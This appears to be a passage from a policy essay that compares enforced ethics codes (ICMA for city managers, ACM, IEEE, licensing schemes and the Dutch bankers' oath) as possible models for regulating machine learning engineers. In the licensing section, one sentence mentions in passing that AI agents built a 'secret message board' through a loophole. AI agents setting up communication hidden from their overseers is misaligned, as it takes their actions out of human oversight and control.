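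From fiscal year 2020 to 2024, ICMA received 351 complaints, opened 124 reviews, and found a violation in 69 of them. Non-members brought 19 of the 124 reviews, and ICMA found a violation in only five of those (about 26%), compared with 61% of the other 105. In three of the five, a member had filed the same complaint, so non-members acting alone brought only two of the 69 cases in which ICMA found a violation. Both ended in private censures.

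Based on these numbers, ICMA loses very little by restricting complaints from outsiders, and it may spare some innocent managers months under review. It also cannot discipline a non-member who breaks confidentiality. Cowles noted that people who can no longer complain to ICMA may have other options, such as a state ethics commission.

The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion, since nineteen reviews in five years is fewer than four a year. Staff were already turning away weak complaints, and 227 of the 351 never became reviews. ICMA's published data don't show how many of those 227 came from outsiders, or how many of the 19 complainants had first-hand knowledge and could still file today, so it is impossible to tell how many complaints the new rule would have stopped. Outsiders may also fail more often because they don't know the code well or can't get the right documents, rather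 than because they are acting in bad faith.

The change also raises a question of principle. The code promises service to residents, but a resident or reporter who finds a violation in the city's records must now find a member willing to file the complaint, and no member is obliged to do so. Long before the change, Benavides and Dicke warned that everyone who knows about a corrupt act may have an interest in hiding it.

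The new confidentiality provision may matter more than the restriction on who can file, though ICMA's explanations focus mostly on the restriction. Complainants must not discuss a case with anyone unless it ends in public censure, and ICMA may now refuse to process a complaint that can't remain confidential. If a council member files a well-documented complaint and then answers a reporter's questions about it, ICMA could have grounds to drop the case.

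## Why a sanction matters to a city manager and whether enforced codes change conduct

Some councils hire or keep a manager even when ICMA disapproves of that person's conduct. Matthew Spoor, the city manager of Safety Harbor, Florida, left for a job with the city of St. Petersburg and had second thoughts after six weeks. He contacted two of the finalists for his old post, and one of them withdrew. The council gave Spoor the job back, and ICMA publicly censured him for interfering in the recruitment. ICMA's ethics director accepted in *Want Better Ethics* that rehiring him was "certainly their prerogative".

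For a sanction to damage a career, the manager has to need a job from an employer that knows about it and minds.

### A national market of small employers

City managers have many possible employers, most of them small. In California alone, 468 cities use the council-manager system, according to a 2016 study cited by Claremont McKenna College. For its *2018 Ethics in Local Government Survey*, ICMA emailed 3,093 members who were chief administrators of American local governments. About two-thirds of them worked in places with fewer than 25,000 people, and only 83 in places with 250,000 or more.

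Each of these governments has one top job, so a manager who wants a bigger one usually has to move, and one who is dismissed has to find another council to work for. Many would also struggle to use their experience outside local government. When Claremont McKenna College surveyed California's city managers, most had worked extensively in local government before their appointment, and a large majority had advanced degrees in subjects such as public policy and public administration.

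ICMA's caseload suggests that managers do change jobs, sometimes too soon. In its review of fiscal year 2018, ICMA reported that about 10% of the complaints it investigates each year concern members who left a job too soon. ICMA's 2011 magazine column *Professional Fouls* criticized members who accepted a post and never turned up because they had decided to stay where they were or had found something better. One community trying to hire its first manager lost its choice to a city that paid more. These cases can't show how often an ordinary manager changes jobs, but they suggest that councils compete for the same people.

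A city manager can evidently have a career without joining ICMA, though the association's figures allow only a rough estimate of how many managers belong. By its count, about 3,500 municipalities with at least 2,500 residents have council-manager government. Its 2018 mailing list included 2,735 chief administrators of municipalities. If all of them had worked in those 3,500 places, about 78% of the places would have had a manager who was a member. The true share was probably lower, because some of the members on the list worked in smaller places or under elected mayors.

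### Whether employers hear about a sanction, and whether they mind

A public censure is hard to hide from a current employer because ICMA notifies the governing body. ICMA doesn't notify future employers, so a council hiring five years later, or its recruiter, has to look the candidate up. Public censures never expire, according to Benavides and Dicke, and a search would probably find one, but not one of the more common private censures.

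ICMA can also withdraw its manager credential. It withdrew one manager's for five years over a pattern of unprofessional conduct toward subordinates (ICMA, 2022). Credentialed managers can put "ICMA-CM" after their names, so an attentive employer might notice that the letters were gone. The loss would still do the manager little harm if the employer had never cared about the credential.

The 2018 survey is the best evidence on how seriously employers take the code. Of the 669 respondents who answered the question, 56.1% said their local government used the ICMA code as a reference, but only 2.2% said it required employees to sign the code. The second figure is about staff in general, so it would not include contracts that hold only the manager to the code, which ICMA says some councils use.

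Job advertisements don't seem to be a major reason a sanction matters to a city manager. Nearly half of the local governments in the survey considered ethics when they recruited, and about a third of those, or roughly one in six of all those surveyed, mentioned their commitment to ethics in the job announcement. The question was about ethics in general, so the share that cited the ICMA code was presumably smaller.

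Even these figures may be too favourable. The survey went only to ICMA members, only 27.1% of recipients completed it, and managers who care about ethics were probably more likely to respond. Just 6.4% of respondents said their government used the code of the American Society for Public Administration, which Benavides and Dicke describe as having no real system for monitoring compliance. That low figure doesn't show that employers prefer an enforced code, because ICMA was surveying its own members.

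Many employers know the code, but few have made it binding on their staff. A sanction works mostly by making a council aware that a manager broke the code, and the council can decide that the violation doesn't matter.

### What happened to some managers after a censure

In 2019 ICMA publicly censured Charles Coney, the city manager of Americus, Georgia, for having held a council seat in one city while working for another local government. The mayor of Americus told Alston (2019), in *Americus city manager censured by international organization*, that he still had full confidence in Coney and saw no repercussions for his employment. Coney's contract had required him to give up the council seat, and he had done so on the day he started.

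Jennifer Thompson, the member who won a school board seat and kept it, was an assistant to the city manager of Rochelle, Illinois, a job that didn't require ICMA membership. ICMA offered her a private censure if she gave up the seat, according to the Rochelle News-Leader's *City's Thompson censured by ICMA for ethics violation*. She refused, accepted the public censure and left ICMA. The newspaper reported that the censure affected only her standing with the association, and her boss said he stood behind her "a thousand percent".

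ICMA also publicly censured a manager who joined the ticket of a candidate for governor, even though his whole council supported the candidacy and agreed to let him work part-time during the campaign.

All three broke the rule on political neutrality, which matters more to the profession than it did to their employers. ICMA has pointed out that American law doesn't require local government managers to stay out of campaigns. A council that had been happy to let its manager run for office was unlikely to fire him for it.

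ICMA's sanction may also add little in the worst cases, such as that of the manager with the city credit card, whom a judge barred from public office. A censure is probably most useful in the cases in between, such as when a manager mistreats employees and then resigns quietly, because the next council might otherwise hear nothing about it.

These stories may understate the damage to careers. A local newspaper can easily report that a mayor supports a manager, but it is unlikely to find out that another city dropped the same manager from a shortlist two years later. A proper test would follow censured managers for several years and compare their jobs and pay with those of similar managers with clean records. It would also have to separate the effect of the censure from the effect of the conduct, since a manager who stole from the city would have trouble finding work even if ICMA had not censured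 them.

A sanction could still deter people even if it ends few careers. Benavides and Dicke suggest that some members probably obey the code because they fear public humiliation, and note that a sanction works better when members value what the association can take away. A manager who has spent twenty years among the same colleagues has more to lose in this way than Thompson, who joined in 2020 to expand her knowledge.

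### Advice before anyone complains

ICMA also tries to prevent violations by giving confidential advice, which members seek far more often than they face a review. Certified city planners in the United States have a similar arrangement, and they too seek advice more often than they face misconduct cases. The American Planning Association's *Planning Ethics* reports 135 informal inquiries and 15 misconduct cases for 2018.

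Cowles, who was a town manager before she became ICMA's ethics director, lists conflicts of interest, difficult relations with the council and political neutrality among the subjects that members raise. Many others ask whether they have a good enough reason to leave a job before two years. ICMA argues that an impartial outsider can help a member notice a bias or find an option they missed.

The most valuable part of ICMA's advice is probably its independence from the manager's employer. A manager who thinks the council is asking for something improper may not want to raise it with the city attorney, who often works for the same council. ICMA's staff have no stake in the answer. They can also give the manager a reason to take back to the council, since "my profession doesn't allow this" is easier to say to an employer than "I don't want to".

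However, advice only helps members who realise they need it. Before Thompson ran for the school board, she and her boss checked with the city attorney and the county's state's attorney that she could lawfully hold both positions. She also contacted the state elections board and the attorney general's office. She said she didn't know ICMA had a rule against running for office, and one call to its ethics staff would have settled the question. The number of inquiries also doesn't measure how many members followed the advice, or how many would have done the right thing without it.

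Advising machine learning engineers would be easier than disciplining them, because advice requires neither the employer's records nor a sanction that employers respect. But an engineer might have to reveal something confidential about a model to ask for advice.

### What low case counts can't show

ICMA sanctions about one member in a thousand each year, but we can't tell from the case counts how many members break its code. The yearly rate could be about one in a thousand, if every violation leads to a sanction, or about one in twenty, if only one violation in fifty does. Benavides and Dicke acknowledge that they don't know how many violations go undiscovered or how many members the sanctions deter.

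A change in the number of sanctions would be just as hard to interpret, because an increase could mean that managers were behaving worse or that their colleagues had become more willing to report them.

Researchers can't get the missing data from employers, because few keep records of ethics violations. In the 2018 survey, 80.9% of local governments did not track violations, and only 55% had an established process for reporting ethics problems. About 13% had an ethics or compliance officer, who typically spent a tenth of a full-time job on that work. Researchers therefore have no reliable estimate of how much misconduct there is for ICMA to find.

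### Corruption in cities with managers

Convictions for corruption are a better measure than complaints to ICMA because they don't depend on the association's procedures. *Ethics by Design* (Nelson and Afonso, 2019) compares forms of government using the 146 corruption cases that ended in a conviction in American cities of more than 10,000 people between 1990 and 2010. Cities with council-manager government were 57% less likely to have corruption, according to the National Civic League's *Study Shows Less Corruption in City Manager Systems*.

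That is a large difference, but managers may not be the cause. Cities choose their form of government, and those that hire a manager may already have had cleaner politics than those that keep a powerful mayor. Convictions also depend on a prosecutor finding the crime and deciding to pursue it.

The follow-up study, *Hot town, corruption in the city*, published in 2025, tried to address the first problem. It extended the data to 2020 and tested two opposing theories. One is that voters watch an elected mayor more closely than an appointed manager, so cities with mayors should be less corrupt. The other is that managers' training and career incentives make corruption less likely. The researchers used each city's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to choose council-manager government, a measure called a propensity score. They then compared cities with and without managers that had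 similar scores. Council-manager government still reduced the risk of corruption. The method can adjust only for differences that the researchers measured, but the result makes the original finding harder to dismiss.

Neither study tests the ICMA code. A council-manager city may employ someone who never joined ICMA, and some ICMA members work under elected mayors. Council-manager government also puts a trained administrator in charge who has no campaign to fund and whom the council can dismiss at any time, and any of these differences could reduce corruption without a code. To isolate the code's effect, researchers would have to compare members with non-members under the same form of government, and even then, more honest managers might be more likely to join.

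### Having a code and enforcing it

Research on codes in other workplaces addresses the question more directly. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. Enforcing a code was associated with fewer unethical choices, but merely having one made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for other features of the organisation.

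Other research is slightly more favorable to codes. A doctoral dissertation, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, also used meta-analysis and found benefits from codes themselves as well as from enforcement and top management support, though it described the underlying studies as mixed. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, proposed that a business code's effect depends on several factors, including its content and how often the company communicates about it. The disagreement is therefore mainly over whether a code does anything without this support, since both meta-analyses found that enforcement helps.

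*Good apples in good barrels* (Slaughter, Cooper and Gilliland, 2020) found that enforcement affects conscientious people more than others. That is slightly discouraging, since employers presumably most want to influence careless employees. This limitation may matter less in a profession whose members mostly want to behave well but face pressure from above.

Most of this evidence is about codes that employers enforce. An employer sees its staff every day and can fire them. ICMA can do neither, so enforcement by a professional association could easily have a weaker effect. It could have a stronger effect when the employer is the source of the problem, because a company is unlikely to punish an employee for doing what it wanted.

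*Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (Somers, 2001) compared employers' codes with professional codes in a survey of 613 American management accountants. Management accountants work inside organisations and often belong to a professional body, much as engineers at an AI developer might. Those whose employers had a code saw less wrongdoing at work but were no more likely to report what they saw. Professional codes had no influence on the wrongdoing they saw or their willingness to report it.

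This is probably the most worrying result for anyone who wants to copy ICMA, though it isn't conclusive. Companies that adopt codes may have been more honest to begin with, and a few accountants with a professional code can't be expected to prevent wrongdoing across a whole company. Somers also asked about wrongdoing in the organisation, not the accountants' own conduct, which a professional code is meant to govern. But advocates of a code for engineers hope it will make engineers more willing to speak up, and a professional code did not have that effect among these accountants.

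### An experiment with software developers

In the most relevant experiment, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine having just joined a company as a lead developer. They randomly assigned each person to read that the backbone of the company's culture was either strong ethical standards or the ACM's code of ethics. The group told about the code also saw a short version of it with a link to the full text.

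Everyone then considered 11 situations, most of them adapted from questions that developers had posted online. The topics included collecting users' data, being honest with a customer and reporting a problem. For each situation, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. Leaving out the students who had not looked at it didn't change the result. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made cars run cleaner when it detected a test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would build test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

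Murphy-Hill told his university's news service (NC State, 2018) that the question now was what the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour. The experiment was small enough to miss a modest effect, and the comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics. Participants said what they would do in an imaginary job, where refusing an order had no consequences. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, but others found no effect.

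More importantly, the experiment tested only the effect of reading a code. Participants could not lose a membership or have a letter sent to their employer. The result is a good reason to doubt that publishing a code for machine learning engineers would change much by itself, but it is almost no evidence about whether an enforced code would. It is consistent with the meta-analysis that found no detectable effect from a code's mere existence.

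McNamara and colleagues also describe an earlier study of people who worked with information systems. Codes did little to stop them from misusing computers, while their tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. An engineer on one of a dozen teams working on a model can sincerely deny responsibility for it, so a code that doesn't assign responsibility to specific people may do little to change that engineer's conduct.

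More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the experiment had agreed to build the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 had. The researchers didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, a real case involving a named company may affect engineers more than a general principle does, and ICMA's public censures give its members real cases.

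## Ethics codes and licensing in computing so far

Engineers had ethics codes before city managers did. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted one in 1912. The institute later merged into the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose membership passed 500,000 in 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The ACM introduced its code in 1966, and AAAI adopted one for "AI professionals" in January 2019.

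AAAI's code is demanding. Members should report any sign that a system might cause harm, and may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should keep reassessing it or not deploy it. They should also treat their own ethical judgement as the final guide to whether they take on a piece of work, which is stronger than anything ICMA offers managers.

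ICMA can check whether a manager gave $100 to a candidate, but a panel applying the ACM code would struggle to decide whether an engineer had taken "extraordinary care" over the risks of a machine learning system. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who similarly criticized the ACM and IEEE codes as short, theoretical and lacking in "specific behavioral norms". That may be one reason why reading the ACM code made no detectable difference to the software developers in McNamara's experiment.

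### Who enforces the codes

ACM, IEEE and AAAI can all expel members. But NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning research conferences, has no professional membership to take away. Its codes cover the papers people submit and how they behave at the conference.

| Body | Whom the code covers | Who hears complaints | Heaviest sanction | Published case counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Members, including those of its special interest groups | Its ethics committee and chief executive, then its council or a panel if the member contests the result | Expulsion | 5–10 complaints a year, of which 2–5 can be investigated |
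| IEEE | Members, employees and non-members who take part in its activities | A Conduct Review Committee, with a hearing board and the Board of Directors for formal sanctions | Expulsion | None apparent |
| AAAI | Members | Its Executive Council or a committee the council appoints | Expulsion | None apparent |
| NeurIPS | Authors, reviewers and attendees | The conference's organisers, with ethics reviewers advising on papers | Rejection of a paper or exclusion from the conference | None apparent for violations |

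The ACM figures come from a committee's article in Communications of the ACM and cover the years after ACM revised its code in 2018. ACM had nearly 100,000 members when it revised the code, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. ICMA has far fewer members but receives 50 to 70 complaints a year, which is dozens of times as many per member as ACM receives.

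Computing professionals are probably not dozens of times better behaved. Most of their work happens inside companies, where the only witnesses are colleagues who may not belong to ACM and may not know that it accepts complaints. Those colleagues also have little reason to complain to a body that can't change what the company does.

ACM's procedure would in some ways suit a case about an AI model better than ICMA's. Under the version ACM published in 2022, the chair of the ethics committee could open a case without a complaint, so a newspaper report could have been enough to start one. The chair and the chief executive would then investigate, interviewing people and consulting experts. If the member rejected the proposed penalty, the case went to a hearing before ACM's council, where three-quarters of all council members had to agree that a violation had probably occurred.

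But the same rules let ACM decline any case in which "another organization or institution has a more substantial interest", or wait until that organisation had dealt with it. An AI developer would nearly always have the more substantial interest in how its own engineers tested a model. Complaints also normally had to arrive within 180 days of the violation, and a flaw in a model can easily go unnoticed for longer than that. ACM revised the policy in March 2024, and since then a separate committee, rather than ACM's president, has decided appeals.

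Marty Wolf, who chaired the ACM committee that judges ethics cases, reported that only four of its 21 members came from industry, as far as he knew. Engineers at an AI developer might trust a committee made up mostly of professors less readily than city managers trust a panel of their peers. Wolf wrote in *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* that the committee held dozens of meetings about complaints in the year to June 2024, but he didn't report how many cases it had decided.

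IEEE strengthened its enforcement in 2021, when it set up the Conduct Review Committee and extended the time limit for reporting a violation from two years to five, according to its member magazine, The Institute (2021). In its *Notice to Membership* (2023), IEEE named a senior member it had suspended for five years and cited the part of the code he had broken, but did not describe what he had done.

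IEEE's decisions can also survive a challenge in court. In December 2025 a New York appeals court upheld IEEE's removal of the president of its Signal Processing Society, whom it had also barred from leadership positions until the end of 2027. IEEE had found that her statements harmed another member's reputation. The court's opinion, published by FindLaw as *Min Wu v. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, Inc*, treated the bylaws as a contract between IEEE and its members and found that IEEE had followed its own procedures. However, the case concerned a dispute between members and a post inside IEEE, not the safety of anything an engineer had built.

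### When IEEE defended engineers who spoke up

For about 20 years IEEE also tried to help engineers who got into trouble for following the code. In 1972 three of its members at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the San Francisco rail system, found safety problems in the design of the automatic train control. Their supervisor did nothing, so they went to senior management, and BART fired them. When they sued, IEEE's lawyers filed a brief arguing that engineers have an implied contract to practise ethically, and that firing them for it would be against public policy. The case ended in a settlement.

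Walter Elden's *IEEE Ethics*, in IEEE Spectrum, describes how IEEE used to support members whose jobs were at risk because they had upheld its ethics code. Elden belongs to a group of volunteers who want IEEE to bring this support back, so he isn't neutral, but the cases he describes are specific. In 1978 IEEE set up a committee that could both discipline members and provide this support. The same year, IEEE backed an engineer who had been fired after trying to fix problems with New York's 911 system. It later backed Salvador Castro, whose employer fired him after he found a defect in its infant incubators and tried to get it corrected.

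Castro had called an ethics hotline staffed by IEEE volunteers. A medical engineer met him, assessed his account and agreed that it had merit before the case went to the committee and the board. This is a sensible way to handle a technical dispute, because someone who understands incubators judges whether the complaint is plausible. An engineer worried about a model's safety tests would need a similar service.

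According to Elden, IEEE ended all its ethics support in 1998. A proposed mediation service for engineers and employers never won approval, and a financial aid fund for members never started. While the support lasted, the engineers who received it had already lost their jobs. Still, it was a serious attempt to address the complaint that engineers see problems but can't act on them, whereas the codes in force today mostly rely on engineers having the courage to act.

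### Why expulsion costs so little, and what a conference can withhold

Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann point out in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that ACM and IEEE cannot control who practises software engineering. An engineer expelled from either could keep working, much like the assistant in Rochelle, Illinois, who left ICMA after it censured her and kept her job.

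A violator's employer may not even find out, because ACM has generally shared its findings only with people who need to know them. In 2021 ACM asked a committee whether it should disclose more, and the committee drafted a policy that would let ACM tell a violator's employer and the leaders of the affected community about serious cases. A law firm that reviewed the draft warned that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant", even though the draft did not require ACM to name anyone publicly. ICMA and IEEE evidently accept that risk.

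ACM has much more power over people who publish research, because it runs journals and conferences where they want to publish. It can refuse their papers, and its publications policies already allow it to contact their employers. These policies apply to every author and reviewer, whether or not they are ACM members.

ACM uses this power often. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 376 complaints about publications from fiscal year 2017 to 2025. By the time of the update, ACM had investigated and resolved 183 of them, finding a violation in 115. The committee's article in Communications of the ACM put the number of complaints at about 100 a year, but the highest annual figure in the update is 82. ACM banned one person for 25 years after conference organisers added citations of their own work to other people's papers. It banned a professor for one year for failing to check a paper whose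 student authors had used AI to generate the reference list.

ACM held the professor responsible for failing to supervise the work, even though only the students had used the tool. An ethics body for machine learning engineers would need a similar rule for people who direct AI agents. But the ACM case was easy to prove because anyone could look up the references and see that they were false.

Conference bans also have gaps. According to SIGCHI, ACM's group for human-computer interaction, ACM checks people against a database of violations before they attend an event, publish a paper or join a committee. Someone banned only from attending can still be an author, as long as a co-author presents the paper. The organiser who runs the check doesn't learn what the person did or how long the ban will last.

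A long publication ban could end an academic's career, but it would matter less to an engineer who builds training systems for a commercial model and never submits papers. A company that develops AI can also publish research on its own website. NeurIPS could reject a paper about a dangerous model, but it could not stop the company from releasing the model.

The offences ACM punishes are also mostly academic. Of the 82 publication complaints in fiscal year 2025, 62 were about authorship, including plagiarism, and 14 were about peer review. Like ICMA, ACM mostly punishes offences that leave documents it can obtain.

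### The attempt to license software engineers

A licence would solve the problem of weak sanctions. Almost one job in four in the United States requires a licence, according to Hadley. City bus drivers and radiologic technicians need one, but the people who build AI systems to do parts of those jobs do not.

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. ACM opposed licensing, calling it "premature" and unlikely to fix the problems of software quality and reliability. These objections are connected. The public takes a licence to mean that its holder knows the methods a competent engineer would use, but this is reassuring only if the profession knows which methods produce reliable software. If it doesn't, the public may trust a licensed engineer's program more than it should.

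Few engineers wanted the licence either. In 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the licensing exams that American states use, introduced an exam for software engineers. Only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the council discontinued it in April 2019. Hadley blames a lack of interest outside Texas, weak enforcement, and generous exemptions even within Texas.

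The exemption for company employees did much to weaken licensing. Texas does not require a licence for a company's full-time staff who design and develop products the company makes. An engineer who offers services to the public may need one, but most software engineers work on their employer's software, so they could keep working without taking the exam.

This exemption would be just as damaging today, because nearly everyone who trains a model at an AI developer is an employee working on the company's own product. A licensing law with the same exemption would not cover the people it was meant for. Demand would also be low again if the licence were optional, because engineers have little reason to study for an exam that no employer asks them to pass. The 81 candidates are good evidence against a voluntary licence but much weaker evidence about the compulsory kind that Sharma and others now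 propose, since hardly anyone had to take the exam.

ACM's doubts about the state of knowledge probably apply even more strongly to machine learning. An exam on how to train and test a model could be out of date by the second time it was given. The exam could cover only older subjects such as statistics and security, but someone could know those well and still miss the loophole that let OpenAI's agents build a secret message board.

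In 1998 software engineers worked for a huge number of employers on everything from payrolls to aircraft, and a single licence made little sense for all of them. The case for licensing is now stronger in one respect, because only a small number of companies train the largest AI models and a legislature could target a much narrower group. Hadley cites Mittelstadt's suggestion of licensing or certifying only developers who build high-risk tools or work for the public sector, such as makers of facial recognition systems for the police. A narrow rule like this would also leave hobbyists and small firms alone.

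### Chartered status in Britain

Britain has taken a less drastic approach, using a voluntary title. BCS awards the title of Chartered IT Professional to people whose experience and competence satisfy its assessors. An employer or customer can check whether someone has it.

BCS has started to adapt this system to AI. It recognises AI expertise within the chartered standard, and has proposed that people in high-stakes AI roles should be registered professionals who meet independent standards of competence and ethics. Registration would then be expected for some jobs, while the rest of the occupation would stay open to anyone.

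Chartered status avoids some of the problems with the American exam. Assessors can look at what an applicant has built and adjust their expectations as methods change, without agreeing on a fixed set of correct answers. BCS also already has a code and a disciplinary process, so it would not need to build an ethics body from nothing. It may end up with the same code as the ACM, since Wolf's report lists work that began in June 2024 on BCS possibly adopting the ACM code.

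The British system still depends on someone asking for the title. If AI developers hire engineers without checking the register, losing a place on it will matter to those engineers about as much as losing ACM membership. Commercial certificates in AI ethics have already had this problem. Hadley mentions programmes from CertNexus and Udemy that were short and seemed to attract few people. A government could give companies a reason to care about registration, without making it compulsory for everyone, by requiring registered staff on the AI projects it pays for.

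### Whether the field is too young

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, thinks computing's main problem is immaturity. In a Stanford HAI interview (*Rob Reich*, 2022), he compared AI science to "a late-stage teenager" that has discovered its powers before learning to control them. Computer science dates only from the 1950s and 1960s, so it has had much less time than medicine and law to develop norms. He argued that its graduates became socially powerful only in the 2000s.

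Reich's best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, became worried about how people might use it and brought biomedical researchers and their societies together. They agreed on a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher edited embryos anyway, other scientists shunned him, conferences withdrew their invitations and journals refused his papers. The Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich asked whether anyone could name an AI scientist who had been treated this way for building a model, and said that almost no one could. He suspected that someone who built a model to predict criminality from faces would lose no professional opportunities.

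The usual reply is that AI is changing too fast for anyone to set lasting standards. ACM made an early version of this argument when it called licensing "premature", and Hadley observes that data scientists are still defining their field. Mittelstadt, as summarised by Corrêa and colleagues, raises the deeper objection that doctors share the goal of restoring health, while the market sets the AI industry's goals. If he is right, time alone won't make machine learning a profession like medicine.

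An ethics code written today should not specify which safety tests an engineer must run in 2030, but it can include lasting rules about honesty. It is wrong for an engineer to hide a failed test from the people deciding on a release, whatever the test measures. AAAI already forbids members to fabricate or falsify data, and no new training method will make that rule obsolete. City managers adopted similar rules when their profession was still new, and those rules have lasted.

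Reich's example is harder, because the person who builds the face-scanning model may be honest about it. Objecting to the model requires a norm about what engineers should refuse to build, and ICMA's code has almost no such norms. Biomedical researchers agreed on one while CRISPR was still new, so a young field can do it. Their line was clear, though, since a researcher either edits an embryo or doesn't. They could also shut out anyone who crossed it, because scientists depend on journals and conferences in a way that engineers at AI developers do not.

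## Enforced codes introduced into banking, finance and other countries' city halls

Every Dutch bank employee has had to answer to an enforced code since 2015, because the law makes their employers take part. This is probably the closest precedent for machine learning engineers, since bank staff also don't depend on journals or a professional society, they do very different jobs inside a small number of private companies, and the evidence of what they did wrong is mostly in their employer's files. It is also discouraging, because the foundation that enforces the code announced in September 2026 that it was giving up.

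### How the Dutch bankers' oath became compulsory

The oath was a response to the financial crisis. The share of Dutch people who trusted banks fell from 53% in 2009 to 26% in 2014 in the Edelman Trust Barometer, an opinion survey. *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of the disciplinary system for the foundation that runs it, traces how the system began. In 2009 a committee appointed by the Dutch banking association, the NVB, recommended that bank directors make a moral declaration. The banks put this into their own code, and parliament then wrote it into law for directors and supervisory board members. In April 2015 the law extended the oath to all bank employees and added a disciplinary system.

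The law requires every bank based in the Netherlands to ensure that its employees, and outside workers who do essential banking work, take an oath or make a secular promise. The bank must also put them under disciplinary rules that an independent, expert outside body applies. Parliament left the rest to the banks. The NVB wrote a code of conduct and assigned enforcement to a new foundation, the Stichting Tuchtrecht Banken.

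In a leaflet for customers, the NVB compared bank employees to doctors, lawyers and civil servants, who also swear oaths. The code requires them to work with integrity and care, to put the client's interests first and not to misuse what they know.

The banks asked for the legal duty. The finance minister agreed that a law would cover every bank, including less keen ones, and would give them all the same rules and starting date. The first version of the bill applied only to staff who could affect a bank's risks or who served customers directly. The NVB had it widened to cover everyone at the banks.

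The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, saw little need for the law because the banks were already setting up discipline voluntarily and the central bank could supervise how they did it. The council also warned that an oath would become routine if such a large and varied group had to take it. The minister went ahead anyway. When the government later considered a similar law for insurers, the council objected again and the government dropped the plan.

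### Who judges a bank employee

Anyone can report a bank employee to the foundation. Its general director investigates and can reject the report, drop the case, offer a settlement or take a complaint to the disciplinary committee. Only the director can bring a complaint. The director can also start an investigation without a report, whereas ICMA usually has to wait for an eligible complainant.

Three to five committee members hear each case in private. The committee must include both experts and people qualified to be judges, and either side can appeal to a second panel. Banks have to cooperate, and the committee can send an accountant to examine a bank's books, though a bank may argue that a particular request is unreasonable. ICMA's volunteers have no comparable way to examine an employer's records.

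In the 2021–22 session of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the minister was asked in writing whether the disciplinary body needed a statute and stronger means of making people cooperate. He replied that discipline develops best within the group itself, that banks had already promised to supply information, and that the central bank could step in.

The committee can order training, issue a reprimand, impose a fine of up to €25,000 or ban someone from banking for up to three years. A private body can make such a ban work because the law brings all Dutch banks into the same system.

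Rulings are published without names, but the foundation also keeps a register of penalties and settlements that banks can check before they hire someone. Entries normally stay on it for three years, counted from the end of any ban. The central bank can also consult it when assessing a future director. The register solves a problem that remains at ICMA, where a council hiring a manager cannot look up a private censure.

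### What the cases were about

Enforcement started slowly. In June 2016, two members of parliament asked the finance minister why the committee had made no rulings in its first year, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2016). Herregodts and colleagues counted the reports and rulings up to the end of 2023.

| Year | Reports from banks | Reports from anyone else | Rulings by the disciplinary committee |
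|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from April) | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| 2016 | 18 | 96 | 2 |
| 2017 | 112 | 91 | 13 |
| 2018 | 36 | 328 | 23 |
| 2019 | 41 | 62 | 82 |
| 2020 | 36 | 100 | 22 |
| 2021 | 46 | 106 | 20 |
| 2022 | 54 | 38 | 24 |
| 2023 | 45 | 54 | 28 |
| Total | 391 | 905 | 214 |

Customers and other outsiders sent more than two-thirds of the reports, but 95% of the reports that became complaints came from banks. Outsiders often complained about a bank's policy, although the rules required them to accuse a particular employee. ICMA's experience with complaints from non-members was similar.

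The director also settled 54 cases. Altogether, the system punished roughly one bank employee in 2,300 each year, less than half of ICMA's rate.

The 214 rulings include 76 about employees who had copied customers' signatures. Of the other 141 rulings that the researchers found on the foundation's website, 42 were about employees who had looked at customers' accounts without a business reason. The cases from 2022 included five people who had moved money into their own accounts, four who had taken confidential data out of the bank's secure systems, and one who had claimed expenses for kilometres never driven.

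The committee upheld 131 of those 141 complaints at least in part and imposed a ban in 101 of them. The bans lasted from two weeks to three years. They may be less severe than they look, because 114 of the 141 employees had already left the bank where the conduct took place. The cases that the foundation closed with a committee ruling in 2023 took an average of 618 days, so someone might have been out of banking for more than a year by the time the committee banned them.

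An employee's chance of facing discipline also depended on the employer. One of the four largest banks had reported 215 cases since 2015, and another had reported five. The researchers attribute the gap to the banks' different reporting policies, and differences in size or honesty are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

### Whether discipline reached senior decisions

The Dutch bankers' oath has been enforced against a bank's leaders at least once. In 2018 ING proposed a large pay rise for its chief executive, Ralph Hamers. A former head of supervision at the NVB, the Dutch banking association, complained that Hamers and two members of ING's supervisory board, Jeroen van der Veer and Henk Breukink, had not made the moral judgement the oath requires when they prepared and announced the proposal. Five years later the case ended in reprimands for all three, according to HRIF.EU's *het bancaire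 tuchtrecht kan opgeheven* (2026).

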